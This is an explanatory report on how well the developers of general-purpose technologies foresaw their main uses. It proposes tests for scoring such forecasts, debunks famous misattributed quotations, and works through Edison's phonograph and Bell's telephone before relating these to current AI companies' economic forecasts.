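# How well the developers of general-purpose technologies predicted their main uses

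## General-purpose technologies and forecasts of their use

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity, the computer and the internet are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). The people who build such technologies and the companies that first sell them often predict early on how customers will use them. Years later, anyone can compare those predictions with actual use. This comparison is of practical use because AI companies now publish forecasts about their own products and lawmakers have started to cite them.

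### The three features

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defined general-purpose technologies in the way most economists still do. Such a technology reaches most sectors, has room to keep improving after it first works, and has "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in it makes it worthwhile for people elsewhere to invent things that depend on it. Electricity meets all three criteria. Factories, homes and railways adopted it, generators and motors improved for decades, and the motors gave factory owners a reason to redesign whole workplaces. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996) describes how moving a factory from steam or water to electric power required a new layout of machinery and new relationships among employees. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), knock-on innovations like these are often the source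 of a general-purpose technology's greatest economic impact.

*AI and the Economy* also counts AI as a general-purpose technology without reservation. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, are more cautious, and find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code) qualifies. They have ample evidence that the technology is improving, since the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Their examples of inventions that build on it are software agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims, and ChatGPT itself, a conversational interface to models that people had previously reached by writing programs or through a less accessible website.

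Estimates of how widely AI is used vary greatly between surveys. Baily and colleagues compare two surveys of firms. The US Census Bureau found about 17% of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% in November 2025. Most of the gap is probably due to sampling, since the Census Bureau draws a representative sample, in which nearly every firm is small, while McKinsey's respondents are mainly large corporations. Workers' answers also vary with the wording of the question. In a Gallup poll at the end of 2025, half of US workers had used AI at work at some point and 13% used it daily.

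A technology's main use is the use with the largest share on a stated measure (time, traffic, revenue or number of users) at a stated date. If they don't specify the measure and date, two people can name different main uses for the same technology and both be right.

### Why wide applicability makes use hard to forecast

A parking meter has one use, which its designer knew before drawing it, so the only things left to forecast are how many meters cities will buy and how soon. Each of the three features of a general-purpose technology makes forecasting harder.

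A general-purpose technology has many possible uses because it reaches so many sectors, so it is easier to mention its main use than to predict which use will rank first. Suppose a new technology has twenty plausible uses. A developer who lists all twenty will include the main one, but a developer who picks one at random has only a one in twenty chance of being right. Ranking the uses also requires predicting their growth rates, since a use that doubles every year will, within five years, overtake one that starts thirty times larger and doesn't grow.

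The improvement of a general-purpose technology also makes its main uses harder to predict. At launch, the technology is usually expensive and unreliable, so the people who buy it are those who need it badly enough to put up with that. These are the customers the developer meets, and how they use the technology may be a poor guide to how people will use it once the price has fallen a hundredfold.

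Some uses of a general-purpose technology are impractical until other people invent a complementary technology. To forecast such a use, a developer would have to foresee that invention as well as its own work.

*Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* notes that economic models offer little help in predicting when the next big idea will arrive, but argues that once a general-purpose technology is identified, economists can say something about when firms will adopt it and for what purpose. Much depends on what each firm must spend to adapt its own work to the technology, and on the technology's distinct benefit. Steam was a new source of power, for example, and the internet made communication easier. This approach applies only after people have recognised a technology as general-purpose, and a developer usually has to predict its uses before then. Knowing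 the distinct benefit, such as easier communication, also narrows the range of likely uses but doesn't rank them.

### Four kinds of forecast

People who argue about whether somebody "predicted" a technology are often talking about different things. Take an invented company that is about to sell a pocket sensor that recognises smells. It could publish any of these:

- A forecast of capability, about what the technology will be able to do: "Within three years the sensor will detect spoiling milk a day before a person can."
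- A forecast of diffusion, about how fast and how far it will spread: "Ten million households will own one within five years."
- A forecast of use, a dated statement of what people will do with it: "Five years from now, eight owners in ten will use it mainly to check food."
- A forecast of effects, about what will follow from all this: "In the fifth year, the sensor will cut household food waste by 160 million kilograms."

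The forecast of effects depends on the other three. The company calculated its forecast saving of 160 million kilograms by multiplying eight million food-checking households by 20 kilograms each. Suppose the sensor works exactly as promised and ten million households buy it, but only one in ten uses it to check food. Most of the others use it to find out whether their teenage children have been smoking. The saving is then 20 million kilograms, an eighth of the forecast, even though the company was wrong only about use and not about the engineering or sales. Its forecast also left out the sensor's effects on family life and its use by employers to check staff for signs of illness. The employers' use would be a misuse, meaning a harmful use that the developer did not intend.

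Forecasts usually mix claims about a technology's capabilities, diffusion, uses and effects. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a set of economic scenarios in September 2026. Fortune (2026) summarised one in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 but firms do not yet use it for all of that work, the economy grows at twice its normal rate, and knowledge workers' wages stall. This scenario includes a capability, a remark about diffusion and two effects, but hardly any forecast of use, because "knowledge work" covers tasks as different as preparing tax returns and writing novels.

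Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* distinguishes the company's Economic Index, which measures how people use AI now, from its scenario model, which looks ahead to jobs and growth. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the economic future is hard to predict because the pace of both capabilities and diffusion is uncertain. The smell sensor example suggests that use is uncertain too. The economist Nathan Rosenberg made a similar complaint in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, arguing that earlier writing on innovation focused so much on "Will it work?" that it neglected the uncertainties that come afterwards.

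### Who counts as a developer, and what a developer knows

In this report, a developer is the inventor, engineering team or company that built the technology or first sold it. Rivals, users, journalists and professional forecasters are outsiders. A newspaper's misjudgment of an invention is not evidence about the inventor's foresight, but popular collections of bad predictions tend to ignore the distinction between developers and outsiders.

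People at the same company can also make different forecasts. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as straddling two positions on jobs. Its in-house economist, Peter McCrory, held that serious disruption had not yet shown up in the labour market. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said many times that disruption was coming fast and might call for a response on the scale of a universal basic income. Because "Anthropic predicted" could introduce either opinion, checking a forecast requires knowing who made it and when.

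There are decent reasons to expect a technology's developers to predict its uses better than outsiders. They know the technology, including what will soon become cheap or reliable. They control the design, so they can partly make their forecasts come true. For example, a company that expects office workers to be its main customers will build features and set prices that suit offices. Developers also see early usage data. Anthropic's index draws on records of what people ask Claude to do, which no outsider can consult in full. Even so, Anthropic (2026) grants in its Economic Policy Framework that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story". Early users of one product may also differ from later users of the whole technology.

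There are about equally good reasons to expect developers' predictions to be worse. Developers usually start from a particular problem, and they can keep associating the invention with it. At a 1994 conference, Rosenberg observed that people had repeatedly thought of a new technology as "a mere supplement" to an existing one, meant to fix its known weaknesses (Stanford University News Service, *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*). He added that understanding how a device works is very different from anticipating what people might do with it.

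Developers lack some of the knowledge they need to forecast how their technology will be used. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation by users, argued in a 1998 article (listed in the *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*) that information about a local problem is often "sticky", meaning costly to move from one place to another. When it is, he argued, problem-solving tends to shift from specialist suppliers towards the people who have the problem. If he is right, a dentist may find the best use of a general tool in dentistry before the tool's maker has heard of the need.

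Developers also have a stake in the outcome. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that the claims of technology chief executives are bound up with "their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". This motive does not make a forecast false. Someone raising money has an obvious reason to exaggerate how capable the product will be and how much it will change, but it is less clear why they would name the wrong use. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about harm they expect from misuse.

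### Two views, and why the answer matters now

One view is that developers systematically miss the main use. Rosenberg, the best-known source of this view, wrote of a "remarkable inability" to foresee the uses to which new technologies would soon be put. Another view is that developers often name the main use but misjudge how important it will be. The two are easily confused. The Boston Fed, summarising Rosenberg's argument, wrote that leading scientists and businesspeople had failed to anticipate "future uses and larger markets". These are separate failures, because a person can foresee a use and still think that only a few hundred customers will want it.

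Developers' early documents should show whether they missed the main use or misjudged its importance. A use they missed will be absent from their patents, proposals and launch announcements, while one they underrated will appear, perhaps far down a list or with a low estimate. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a developer named the use, ranked it first and built the product for it. Both views could also be wrong, and developers could turn out to be fairly good at predicting main uses.

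If developers tend to miss the main use of their technology, an AI company's list of expected uses is a poor guide, and readers should look for evidence elsewhere, mainly among users. If developers instead foresee the uses but misjudge their importance, the list is useful, but readers should distrust its order and its numbers.

Lawmakers are already relying on such forecasts. In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) reported that the senators cited several forecasts about AI and work as their reason, including Amodei's warning that within five years half of junior office jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10–20%. In the press release from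 Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), Hawley credited the same 10–20% to "experts", and the release does not identify the source as the head of an AI company. The bill would only require data collection, which would be worthwhile even if Amodei were wrong.

By March 2026, Warner was urging AI executives to temper their public comments on jobs. Fortune (2026) noted that Amodei had by then moved away from specific figures and was writing about "unusually painful" disruption. A forecast without figures may be more prudent, but it is much harder to check.

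The argument in Europe was about AI's capabilities. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in a letter that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (The National, 2025). More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the remark. The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios" (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).

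Anthropic now plans by scenario as well. In its June 2026 framework, it sets out policies for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level, and says it cannot confidently forecast AI capabilities even a few years ahead. The framework is more modest than the warning from Anthropic's chief executive, and a government could act on either.

Employers also make plans based on what they expect from AI, and early evidence suggests they overestimated its near-term effect on staffing. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 anticipated cutting staff because of AI, and a year later 14% said they had done so. For the following year, 39% expected cuts. Because these were employers' forecasts about their own firms, the shortfall does not show that AI developers predicted poorly, though developers may well have prompted some of the expectations.

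## How to check and score a developer's prediction

Checking a developer's prediction against what happened takes five steps, in this order:

1. Find the original document. A patent, proposal, article, transcript or launch announcement will do. A line in a later book of quotations won't.
2. Date it. A forecast counts only if the developer made it before the use became obvious.
3. Identify the speaker and the audience.
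4. Fix the measure and the date for the main use.
5. Apply three tests. Did the developer name the eventual main use? Did the developer rank it first? Did the developer design or sell the product for it?

The audience affects what developers leave out of a prediction. An inventor drafting a patent has reason to list every use he can think of, an executive addressing shareholders has reason to dwell on sales, and neither has much reason to mention harm.

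The fourth step is needed because a technology's main use can depend on how use is measured. Someone might spend two hours a day watching videos on a phone and forty seconds paying for things with it, while the phone's maker earns more from the payments. Video is then the main use by time, and payment is the main use by revenue. It is best to choose the measure before reading the forecast, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that makes the developer look clever or foolish.

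If a developer lists several uses without ranking them, the ranking test has no result, which is different from a failure. A use missing from one document may appear in another, so "not named" means only that nobody has found the use in the documents they checked.

Most of the trouble comes at the first step, confirming that the developer made the prediction. Lists of bad technology predictions are easy to find, and they usually give a name and a year for each quotation, so the quotations look checked. One such list, George Mason University's *Poor Predictions about Technology*, includes a remark attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM about the market for computers and a Western Union memo about the telephone, neither of which can be traced to an original source. A line about home computers by Ken Olsen, another computer executive, is only slightly better supported.

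### Thomas Watson's five computers

Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. In *Did I.B.M. Really See a World Market "For About Five Computers"?*, Fred Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, reports that the earliest record he found of the "world market" wording is in *Facts and Fallacies*, a book published in 1981, 38 years after the supposed remark. A looser version appeared in May 1965, when the German magazine Der Spiegel wrote that in the early 1950s IBM's boss had put American demand at five machines at most. Kevin Maney, a Watson biographer quoted in *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005), doubts that Watson ever said it.

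IBM's archivists believe the line attributed to Thomas Watson Sr., that there is a world market for about five computers, is a garbled version of something his son said. On 28 April 1953, Thomas Watson Jr. told IBM's annual stockholders' meeting about the IBM 701, the company's first production computer for scientific calculation, which rented for between $12,000 and $18,000 a month. He said IBM had taken a paper plan of the machine to some 20 organisations that might want one, expecting five orders, and got 18.

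If that is the origin, people who retold the story attributed the son's remark to his father, dated it ten years too early, and turned the orders IBM hoped to get from one sales trip into a limit on worldwide demand for computers. They also lost the point of the story, which was that customers had wanted more machines than IBM expected.

IBM underestimated demand for the 701. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 21st*, the company sold nineteen, mainly to the government, military installations and West Coast aircraft makers. *History of Computer Communications* quotes Watson Jr. as recalling that IBM doubled the price without driving customers away. His memory for the numbers wasn't perfect (in his autobiography the trip produced 11 firm orders and 10 possible ones), but IBM was too cautious by either account.

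The three tests can't be applied to any of this, because Watson Jr. was talking about how many machines IBM would place, not what customers would do with them. He was forecasting the diffusion of one model over a short period. The computer engineer Gordon Bell pointed out that even the invented version would have been right for about ten years if Watson had said it in 1943.

### Western Union's memo and its refusal

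In the long version of the Western Union memo, a committee considers an offer from Alexander Graham Bell and his backer Gardiner Hubbard to sell the telephone patent for $100,000. The committee calls the plan to put telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it" and recommends against buying. A short version cites the telephone's "many shortcomings". *Quotes on the Phone* prints two differently worded texts, one dated 1876 and the other 1877, and Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *This 'telephone' device is of no value* (2019) combines two versions into a single report. These inconsistencies suggest that the memo is not genuine.

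Wondermark's *True Stuff*, a history column that draws on research by the telephone historian Phil Lapsley, traces the text of the memo to 1968, when the engineer Richard Levine published it in a journal of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body. The columnist found no mention of the memo in newspapers from 1876 to 1900, and did not find its wording in any document up to 1950. Levine told Lapsley in 2011 that he had combined two similar texts. One had circulated among engineers and businesspeople around Boston in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and he had seen a framed copy on an office wall. The other was in the files of an MIT professor who taught a class on telephone systems. Nobody knows where either text originated.

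The supposed recipient is another sign that the memo is fake. In the story, it went to Chauncey Depew, president of Western Union. But in 1876 Depew was a lawyer for the Vanderbilt railroads. He joined Western Union's board in 1881 and never ran the company.

Western Union probably did refuse to buy the patents, but the evidence for the price is thin. Wondermark could find only one source for the $100,000, a recollection published in 1915 by Bell's former assistant, who was also called Thomas Watson. He remembered that Western Union had turned the offer down "somewhat contemptuously". American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* gives the price as fact, along with a remark by Western Union's president, William Orton, that the telephone was an "electrical toy".

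Depew's 1924 memoir has a better account of the toy remark, though he wrote it nearly half a century later. Late in 1876 Hubbard offered him a one-sixth share for $10,000. Depew asked Orton for advice, and Orton told him that the patent was worthless except as a toy. Orton added that if the device did have any value, Western Union owned an earlier patent by the inventor Elisha Gray and could take the business from Bell. In a later interview Depew said that when he began to waver, Orton came to his house that night to talk him out of investing.

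What Orton told Depew looks more like an attempt to keep money from a competitor than an honest forecast. Orton disliked Hubbard, who had brought an antitrust suit against Western Union and lobbied Congress for a rival, government-run telegraph. Orton had also hired Thomas Edison to improve on Bell's device, which he probably wouldn't have done if he thought the telephone was a toy. Western Union began producing Edison's telephones the following year. Orton may still have underrated the telephone, since most of his telegraph business was short commercial messages and Bell's early instrument had a short range.

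Western Union did not develop the telephone. It entered the business as a rival after Bell and later left under a settlement, according to a historian interviewed by Broadband Breakfast. Orton's opinion, whatever it was, is evidence about how an established company judged someone else's invention.

### Ken Olsen and the computer in the home

Olsen is a more useful case because he was at least a developer. He ran Digital Equipment Corporation, which made computers that were smaller and cheaper than IBM's mainframes. In 1977, he reportedly told a World Future Society convention in Boston that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home.

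Shapiro (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found no record from around 1977 of the remark attributed to Olsen, even in Time magazine, which some retellings cite. A reply under the same heading traces the remark's popularity to *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of mistaken predictions. The book misspells Olsen's name, and its footnote credits the computer writer David Ahl, who had supplied the quotation in 1982. The earliest source traced is therefore Ahl's report, made five years after the speech.

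Olsen didn't deny saying something of the kind. He told Edgar Schein, who published a history of Digital in 2003, that he had been talking about a central computer that would control everything in the home. *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home* (2015) lists tasks people then imagined for such a machine, including switching lights, regulating the temperature, choosing the entertainment and preparing meals. Olsen thought this would be unacceptable but, according to Schein, had no objection to the personal computer.

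His explanation may well be true, but it is also the one we would expect from him, because by the 1990s writers were using the quotation to explain why Digital had been late to personal computers. Snopes reproduces a 1999 example that presents the remark as part of a campaign Olsen had waged against the PC since 1977. Without a transcript, nobody can settle what he meant. According to a TechRadar article, he was wrong even on his own account, given the rise of smart-home technology. That seems only half fair, because although many homes now have computers that run the lights and the heating, Olsen said he objected to one machine running all of it.

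On either reading, Olsen was rejecting a use, so we can't score him from this statement. We would need a document in which he said what people would mainly do with computers.

None of the three is therefore a documented case of a developer missing the main use of its own technology. They are still among the best-known stories on the subject because of selection bias: people repeat failed predictions because they are funny. Maney checked about half a dozen famous technology quotations and found one genuine.

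### Edison's phonograph

American Heritage takes another quotation, which is undated, from *The Experts Speak*. In it, Edison calls his own phonograph "not of any commercial value". Edison published nearly the opposite view in 1878, and that text survives in full.

The phonograph, invented in 1877, was the first machine to record sound and play it back. It makes a good worked example, although it never spread through enough of the economy to be a general-purpose technology. There is a long, dated forecast under the inventor's own name, and historians have traced the business through the decades that followed.

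Edison made his forecast in *The Phonograph and its Future*, an article in the May–June 1878 issue of the North American Review. He wrote it for general readers a few months after the machine's first public demonstrations, while he was finishing a new model for sale. He found no fault with the many guesses in the press but wrote that they were liable to confuse the public, and he promised to keep to "the actual and the probable."

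He then went through about a dozen applications, including dictated letters, books read aloud for blind people and hospital patients, spelling lessons, music, the last words of dying relatives, talking dolls, advertising, the speeches of great men, and clocks that would "send your lover home at ten". The last was a recorder for telephone calls. He thought that without one, people used the telephone mostly for chit-chat.

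Edison called letter-writing and other dictation the phonograph's "main utility" and said he had designed the machine "with a view to its utility for that purpose". He expected a businessman to speak his letter onto a sheet of foil and post it to his correspondent, who would play it back on his own phonograph. This would do away with the clerk and keep the letter private. Edison calculated that a sheet ten inches square could hold about 40,000 words.

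He also judged the machine's defects by the needs of dictation. His assistants could make out every word of a newspaper column played back to them, and the only loss he noticed was in the quality of the voice, which he called "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus". That was true for a business letter but not for a song, and when he discussed the singer Adelina Patti, he conceded that quality was the one thing he could not yet promise.

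He wrote that the phonograph would "undoubtedly be liberally devoted to music". His first examples are set in the home. A friend sings a song in the morning and the household plays it to guests that evening, or a child learns a tune or falls asleep to one. A few paragraphs later he came much closer to describing the record industry. He expected the musical box to be replaced by a machine that reproduced a human singer from metal copies of an original recording. He thought the copying problem was "easy of solution".

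### What people did with it

The early foil recordings were fragile and hard to understand, sales were poor, and Edison turned to other work, including the electric light. *From Talking Machines to Music Machines* (Stephens, 2023) describes how Alexander Graham Bell and his associates took up the idea, patented wax cylinders by 1886 and built a rival machine, the graphophone. They wanted it to capture speech clearly enough for business dictation, a use Edison had also predicted.

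The competition brought Edison back to the phonograph. He built a wax-cylinder model in 1887 and an improved one in 1888, which he promoted in an article that year. He still marketed it mainly to offices. According to the National Park Service, which runs his former laboratory as a museum, the office model had too many controls, kept going out of adjustment and was very unreliable.

The change came from a distributor, the Pacific Phonograph Company, whose manager, Louis Glass, put a coin-operated phonograph in a saloon late in 1889. It could play only one song. According to *The Cultural Impact of Recorded Music*, Glass reported the next year that two such machines had each taken about $1,000 in five months. At five cents a play, that is about 20,000 plays per machine, or around 130 a day.

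Other entrepreneurs opened parlours of these machines. According to Stephens, the parlours began to disappear around 1900, and manufacturers turned to selling redesigned players for the home. By then they had competition from Emile Berliner's gramophone, which played discs but could not record, so nobody could have used it for dictation. Berliner stamped his discs from metal moulds, which made copies cheap. The Victor company took over his American patents, signed opera stars such as Enrico Caruso and came to dominate the market. Edison also sold music and kept making records until October 1929, according to the Library of Congress' *History of Edison Sound Recordings*.

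Dictation survived as a smaller trade. A 1908 photograph shows a department at the retailer Sears where some 200 stenographers typed about 10,000 letters a day from graphophone recordings.

### Scoring the forecast

Scoring a prediction starts with choosing a measure of use and a date. None of these histories breaks down the phonograph business by revenue or hours of use, but all of them describe it as mostly a music business by about 1910, and a measure based on sales or listening time would almost certainly give that result. Choosing 1888 instead would make dictation the main use, in a very small market, and Edison's ranking would look sound. Counting new recordings might well put dictation first even in 1908, because every letter needed its own recording while thousands of people could listen to copies of one song. That would be an odd way to define the phonograph's main use, but it shows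 why the scorer has to state the measure.

With music as the main use in 1910, on sales or listening time, Edison's 1878 article scores as follows.

Edison scores a yes for naming the main use, because he named both music in general and machines that would play copies of professional performances. He did not name the coin-operated machine. The National Park Service is right that it opened a market "neither Edison nor his rivals had considered practical", but it was a way of charging for music. A scorer can make any forecaster fail this test by describing the eventual use narrowly enough, so the description should be no more specific than the measure requires.

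**Ranked first: no.** He ranked dictation first, explicitly.

Edison's prediction fails the "built for" test, because he designed the 1878 machine for dictation and was still selling the phonograph mainly for dictation ten years later. The failure is less clear-cut than it sounds, since he expected the same standard machine to serve most other purposes, and saloon-keepers did use his phonographs to play music. But he had treated tone as inessential, although it matters to people who pay to hear music.

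The article's only forecast with a firm deadline failed. Edison "safely promised" talking dolls for Christmas 1878, but according to Stephens, they went on sale in 1890, worked badly and sold poorly.

The same tests apply to misuses. In his list of what the phonograph had already achieved, Edison included capturing sounds "with or without the knowledge or consent of the source". Secret recording did become a common misuse of sound recorders, so he passes the naming test, although he presented it as a feature and did not say that it might hurt anyone. His claim was also ahead of his equipment, which needed people to talk into the mouthpiece or speak loudly from two or three feet away. He did not rank possible harms, so the ranking test has no result. For a misuse, the "built for" test has to be reversed to check whether the developer built anything to prevent it. Edison described no such safeguard.

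### Using only one test

Edison passes the naming test, because he named recorded music, the phonograph's main use, eleven years before the first coin-operated phonograph. He fails the other two tests, so the verdict depends on which test is used. Stephens writes that neither Edison nor Bell foresaw how their machines would revolutionise the music business. This is fair about the scale of the change, but a reader could easily think Edison never considered music. Together, the three results fit the view that developers often name the main use but misjudge its importance.

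The naming test is the easiest to pass, especially with a list of about a dozen uses like Edison's. The ranking test avoids this weakness, but it can't score the many developers who never rank their uses. The "built for" test relies on what a company did, which is harder to fake than a prediction, though it can underrate a developer who foresaw a use but couldn't yet build for it. This partly excuses Edison for not building for music in 1878, when he recorded on tinfoil, but by 1888 he had wax cylinders and was still selling to offices.

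## What the telephone's developers expected

Alexander Graham Bell predicted the main use of the home telephone on the day the instrument first worked. On 10 March 1876, in Boston, he spoke into a new transmitter and asked his assistant, Thomas Watson, to come to him. Watson, who was in another room and out of earshot, heard the words over the wire and came. Bell wrote to his father that day that telegraph wires would eventually run into houses "just like water or gas", and that friends would "converse with each other without leaving home". Nautilus' *This Is a Great Day with Me* prints the letter in full.

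### Bell's letter and prospectus

The letter is excellent evidence of what Bell predicted. It is dated, and he wrote it to his father, to whom he had nothing to sell, more than a year before anybody could lease a telephone. The Library of Congress, which holds the Bell family's papers, quotes it in *Today in History*. But Bell wrote that "the day is coming" without giving a deadline, so nobody could have shown in 1900 or 1920 that he was wrong, even though most American households still had no telephone. About 42% had one in 1929, and the share did not pass half until after the Second World War.

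Bell's patent, which his backer Gardiner Hubbard filed in February 1876, does not describe who might use the telephone to talk to whom. Its last phrase, reproduced in History of Computer Communications' *Alexander Graham Bell and Bell Telephone Co*, covers the transmission of "vocal or other sounds". Elisha Gray, a rival inventor whose notice reached the Patent Office two hours later, described a use in "actual conversations" between people far apart. But in an 1875 letter to his attorney, quoted by American Heritage, Gray had written that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". When Bell first told Hubbard and his other backer, Thomas Sanders, that he wanted to transmit speech, they called it a toy and urged him to stick to telegraph inventions, from which they expected to make their money.

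Bell set out a fuller forecast in London, in a letter meant to attract British investors. He began by saying that anybody could use the telephone, whereas the telegraph required Morse code. He then imagined cables under or above the streets of a city, with branch wires to private houses, shops and factories, and a central office that could connect any two of them. More wires would join the central offices of different cities, so that people in different parts of the country could talk to each other. He called this a "grand system" and asked the investors to plan for it from the start.

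Historians disagree about when Bell wrote this prospectus. History of Computer Communications places it in the autumn of 1877, but the letter is dated 25 March 1878, and the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who later studied telephone forecasts, also put it in 1878. Bell left for Europe in August 1877 and stayed about a year, so his travels fit either date. The date matters because the first commercial telephone exchange opened in New Haven, Connecticut, in January 1878. If Bell wrote the prospectus in March 1878, as he almost certainly did, he was partly describing a service that a former telegraph manager had been selling for two months. A network that reached private houses and joined distant cities was still a forecast, and Bell's line about friends talking from home was already two years old.

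For the immediate future, Bell wanted the company to offer telephones to different customers, including bankers, merchants, manufacturers, dock companies, hospitals, newspapers, and police and fire stations. Investors in 1878 naturally wanted to hear about customers who could pay right away. Still, the list shows that Bell expected business customers to come first.

### How the companies sold it

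Bell had little to do with selling the telephone. In July 1877 he transferred his rights to Hubbard's daughter Mabel, whom he married that week, and Hubbard ran the business. Since May, Hubbard had been leasing telephones in pairs, one for each end of a private wire that customers had to string themselves. Individuals paid $20 a year and businesses paid $40. The first advertisement offered the $20 rate for "social purposes", so the company was at least willing to market the telephone for social conversation from the start.

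A telephone exchange let a household call every other subscriber, rather than the one place it could reach with a private pair of telephones. It also made service more expensive, because the local agents who bought the switchboards passed on the cost. According to History of Computer Communications, a business telephone on an exchange cost about $100 a year, five times what Hubbard had charged a household for its private pair. Casson, in *The History of the Telephone*, gives lower prices, seldom more than $3 a month, and thought them too low for the companies to survive. In St Louis, one of the few cities where he thought the price was high enough, nine merchants in ten refused to subscribe. A family that wanted to chat with friends was not an obvious customer at such prices, and few of its friends would have had a telephone anyway.

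Theodore Vail, who had run the government's railway mail service, became the Bell company's general manager in 1878. He agreed with Bell that the telephone would grow into a national network, and he began building for it. According to Casson, Vail's contracts confined each local agent to one place and reserved for the company the right to connect cities. The managers were therefore acting on this half of Bell's forecast when the business had only about twelve thousand telephones.

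Telephone companies advertised to businesses first and to households second, and they promoted the telephone to households as a help with errands. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, gives ordering groceries and sending urgent messages as typical suggestions. The companies complained about frivolous calls and told their customers to be businesslike. They began to advertise the pleasure of talking to people only in the 1920s, with slogans for long-distance customers such as "Your voice is you!"

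Histories of the company can make its foresight seem greater than it was. *Telephomania* (2014) describes a "triumphalist" school of historians who see the industry from the point of view of the men who ran AT&T, the company that grew out of Bell's, and who like to trace its origins back to the inventor. AT&T's slogan "universal service" can also mislead. According to a historian interviewed by Broadband Breakfast, AT&T coined the phrase to mean that its own network was the only one that mattered. It was an argument against competitors, who at that time ran separate networks that Bell subscribers couldn't call, but it can be mistaken for Bell's idea of running wires to every house.

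### What people did with it

People were chatting on the telephone almost from the beginning. Thomas Edison, who was then improving the telephone for Western Union, noted this in his 1878 article about the phonograph, only about half a year after the Bell company had leased its three-thousandth telephone. Because a call left no record, he wrote, people could use the telephone only for "simple conversational chit-chat" and for business too minor to write down. He meant this as a criticism, but it also fairly described how millions of people would use the telephone.

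The sociologist Claude Fischer did the best-known research on the subject. In a history of American telephone advertising, Fischer (1990) argued that promoters decided early that people would use the telephone as they used the telegraph, and that customers made it a social tool despite resistance from the industry and its salesmen. For his book *America Calling* (1992), he also ran regressions on census and voter records to find out which households and places adopted the telephone, and drew on interviews with 35 elderly residents of three Californian towns about how people had used it. He concluded that the telephone had quickly become a "technology of sociability", particularly for women. LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) extends the argument to the car, which carmakers had also marketed for purposes other than socializing.

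Advertisements are good evidence of what the companies wanted people to do, and the regressions help to show who had a telephone, but neither shows what people talked about. For that, Fischer relied on people's memories and scattered reports from the time. A *Book Review* of *America Calling* in the education journal JITE called the selection of documents questionable but said the analysis supported the theme that consumers decide which uses prevail.

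One of the reports from the time has numbers. In 1909 a telephone manager in Seattle listened in on a sample of calls passing through a residential exchange and sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose of call | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| "Purely idle gossip" | 30% |
| Orders to shops and other businesses | 20% |
| From home to the subscriber's own business | 20% |
| Social invitations | 15% |
| Everything else | 15% |

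Gossip was already the largest category. Together with invitations, it made up 45% of calls, compared with 40% for the errands and business that the companies advertised. Social calls probably made up an even larger share of the minutes, since gossiping takes longer than placing an order. The manager claimed that other cities had similar rates of gossip. He considered it unnecessary use and wanted to reduce it, partly by limiting the length of calls.

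This was one exchange, and the categories were the manager's own. A woman asking after her sister's health might well have gone down as idle gossip. He also chose a residential exchange, so the figures leave out most of the calls between offices. But he had every reason to hope for a low figure, and he got a high one. (He got it by eavesdropping on his customers, which was itself a misuse of the telephone, and one that no advertisement mentioned.)

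### Mistaken, or protecting revenue?

The companies may have known that their customers loved to chat and still wanted them to stop. Many subscribers paid a flat rate for local calls, so an hour of gossip earned the company nothing extra while it took up a line, sometimes one that several households shared. If so, the companies' advertising was an attempt to steer people towards calls that were cheap to carry, not a forecast of how they would use the telephone.

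Flat rates probably explain much of the hostility to gossip, but not all of it. They applied to local calls, while long-distance customers paid by the minute, so a company that understood the appeal of talking should have urged people to call family in other cities as soon as the lines were good enough. Companies could also have advertised sociability to people without telephones, since each new subscriber paid the flat rate whatever they talked about. Companies that were short of residential customers were slow to try either approach.

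Their reasons for changing also suggest that they had misjudged the demand. According to the *Book Review*, the companies changed their marketing after they noticed that Americans were buying cars instead of telephones. During the Depression, so many families gave up the telephone that the share of households with one fell from 42% to about a third, and Bell did more to encourage social calls. If the managers had known all along that households would pay for conversation, they would probably have promoted it before the slump. In January 1932 Arthur Page, AT&T's vice-president for public relations, told a Boston audience how the telephone had improved people's lives (Page 1932, *Social Aspects of Communication Development*).

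### The telephone as a broadcasting service

Some people in the nineteenth century expected the telephone to be used as radio later was, to carry concerts, plays and news from one place to many listeners. American Heritage cites Bell's own demonstrations as a sign of how natural this idea seemed. At the Philadelphia exhibition in June 1876, he had the judges listen to Hamlet's soliloquy, and for the first transmission from Boston to New York, an organist in Boston played "Yankee Doodle".

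The demonstrations are weak evidence of what Bell expected. His early instrument carried speech in one direction at a time, and he and Watson did not manage a two-way conversation over a line until October 1876, so in June he could show a recitation but not a conversation. Three months before that, he had already written to his father about friends conversing.

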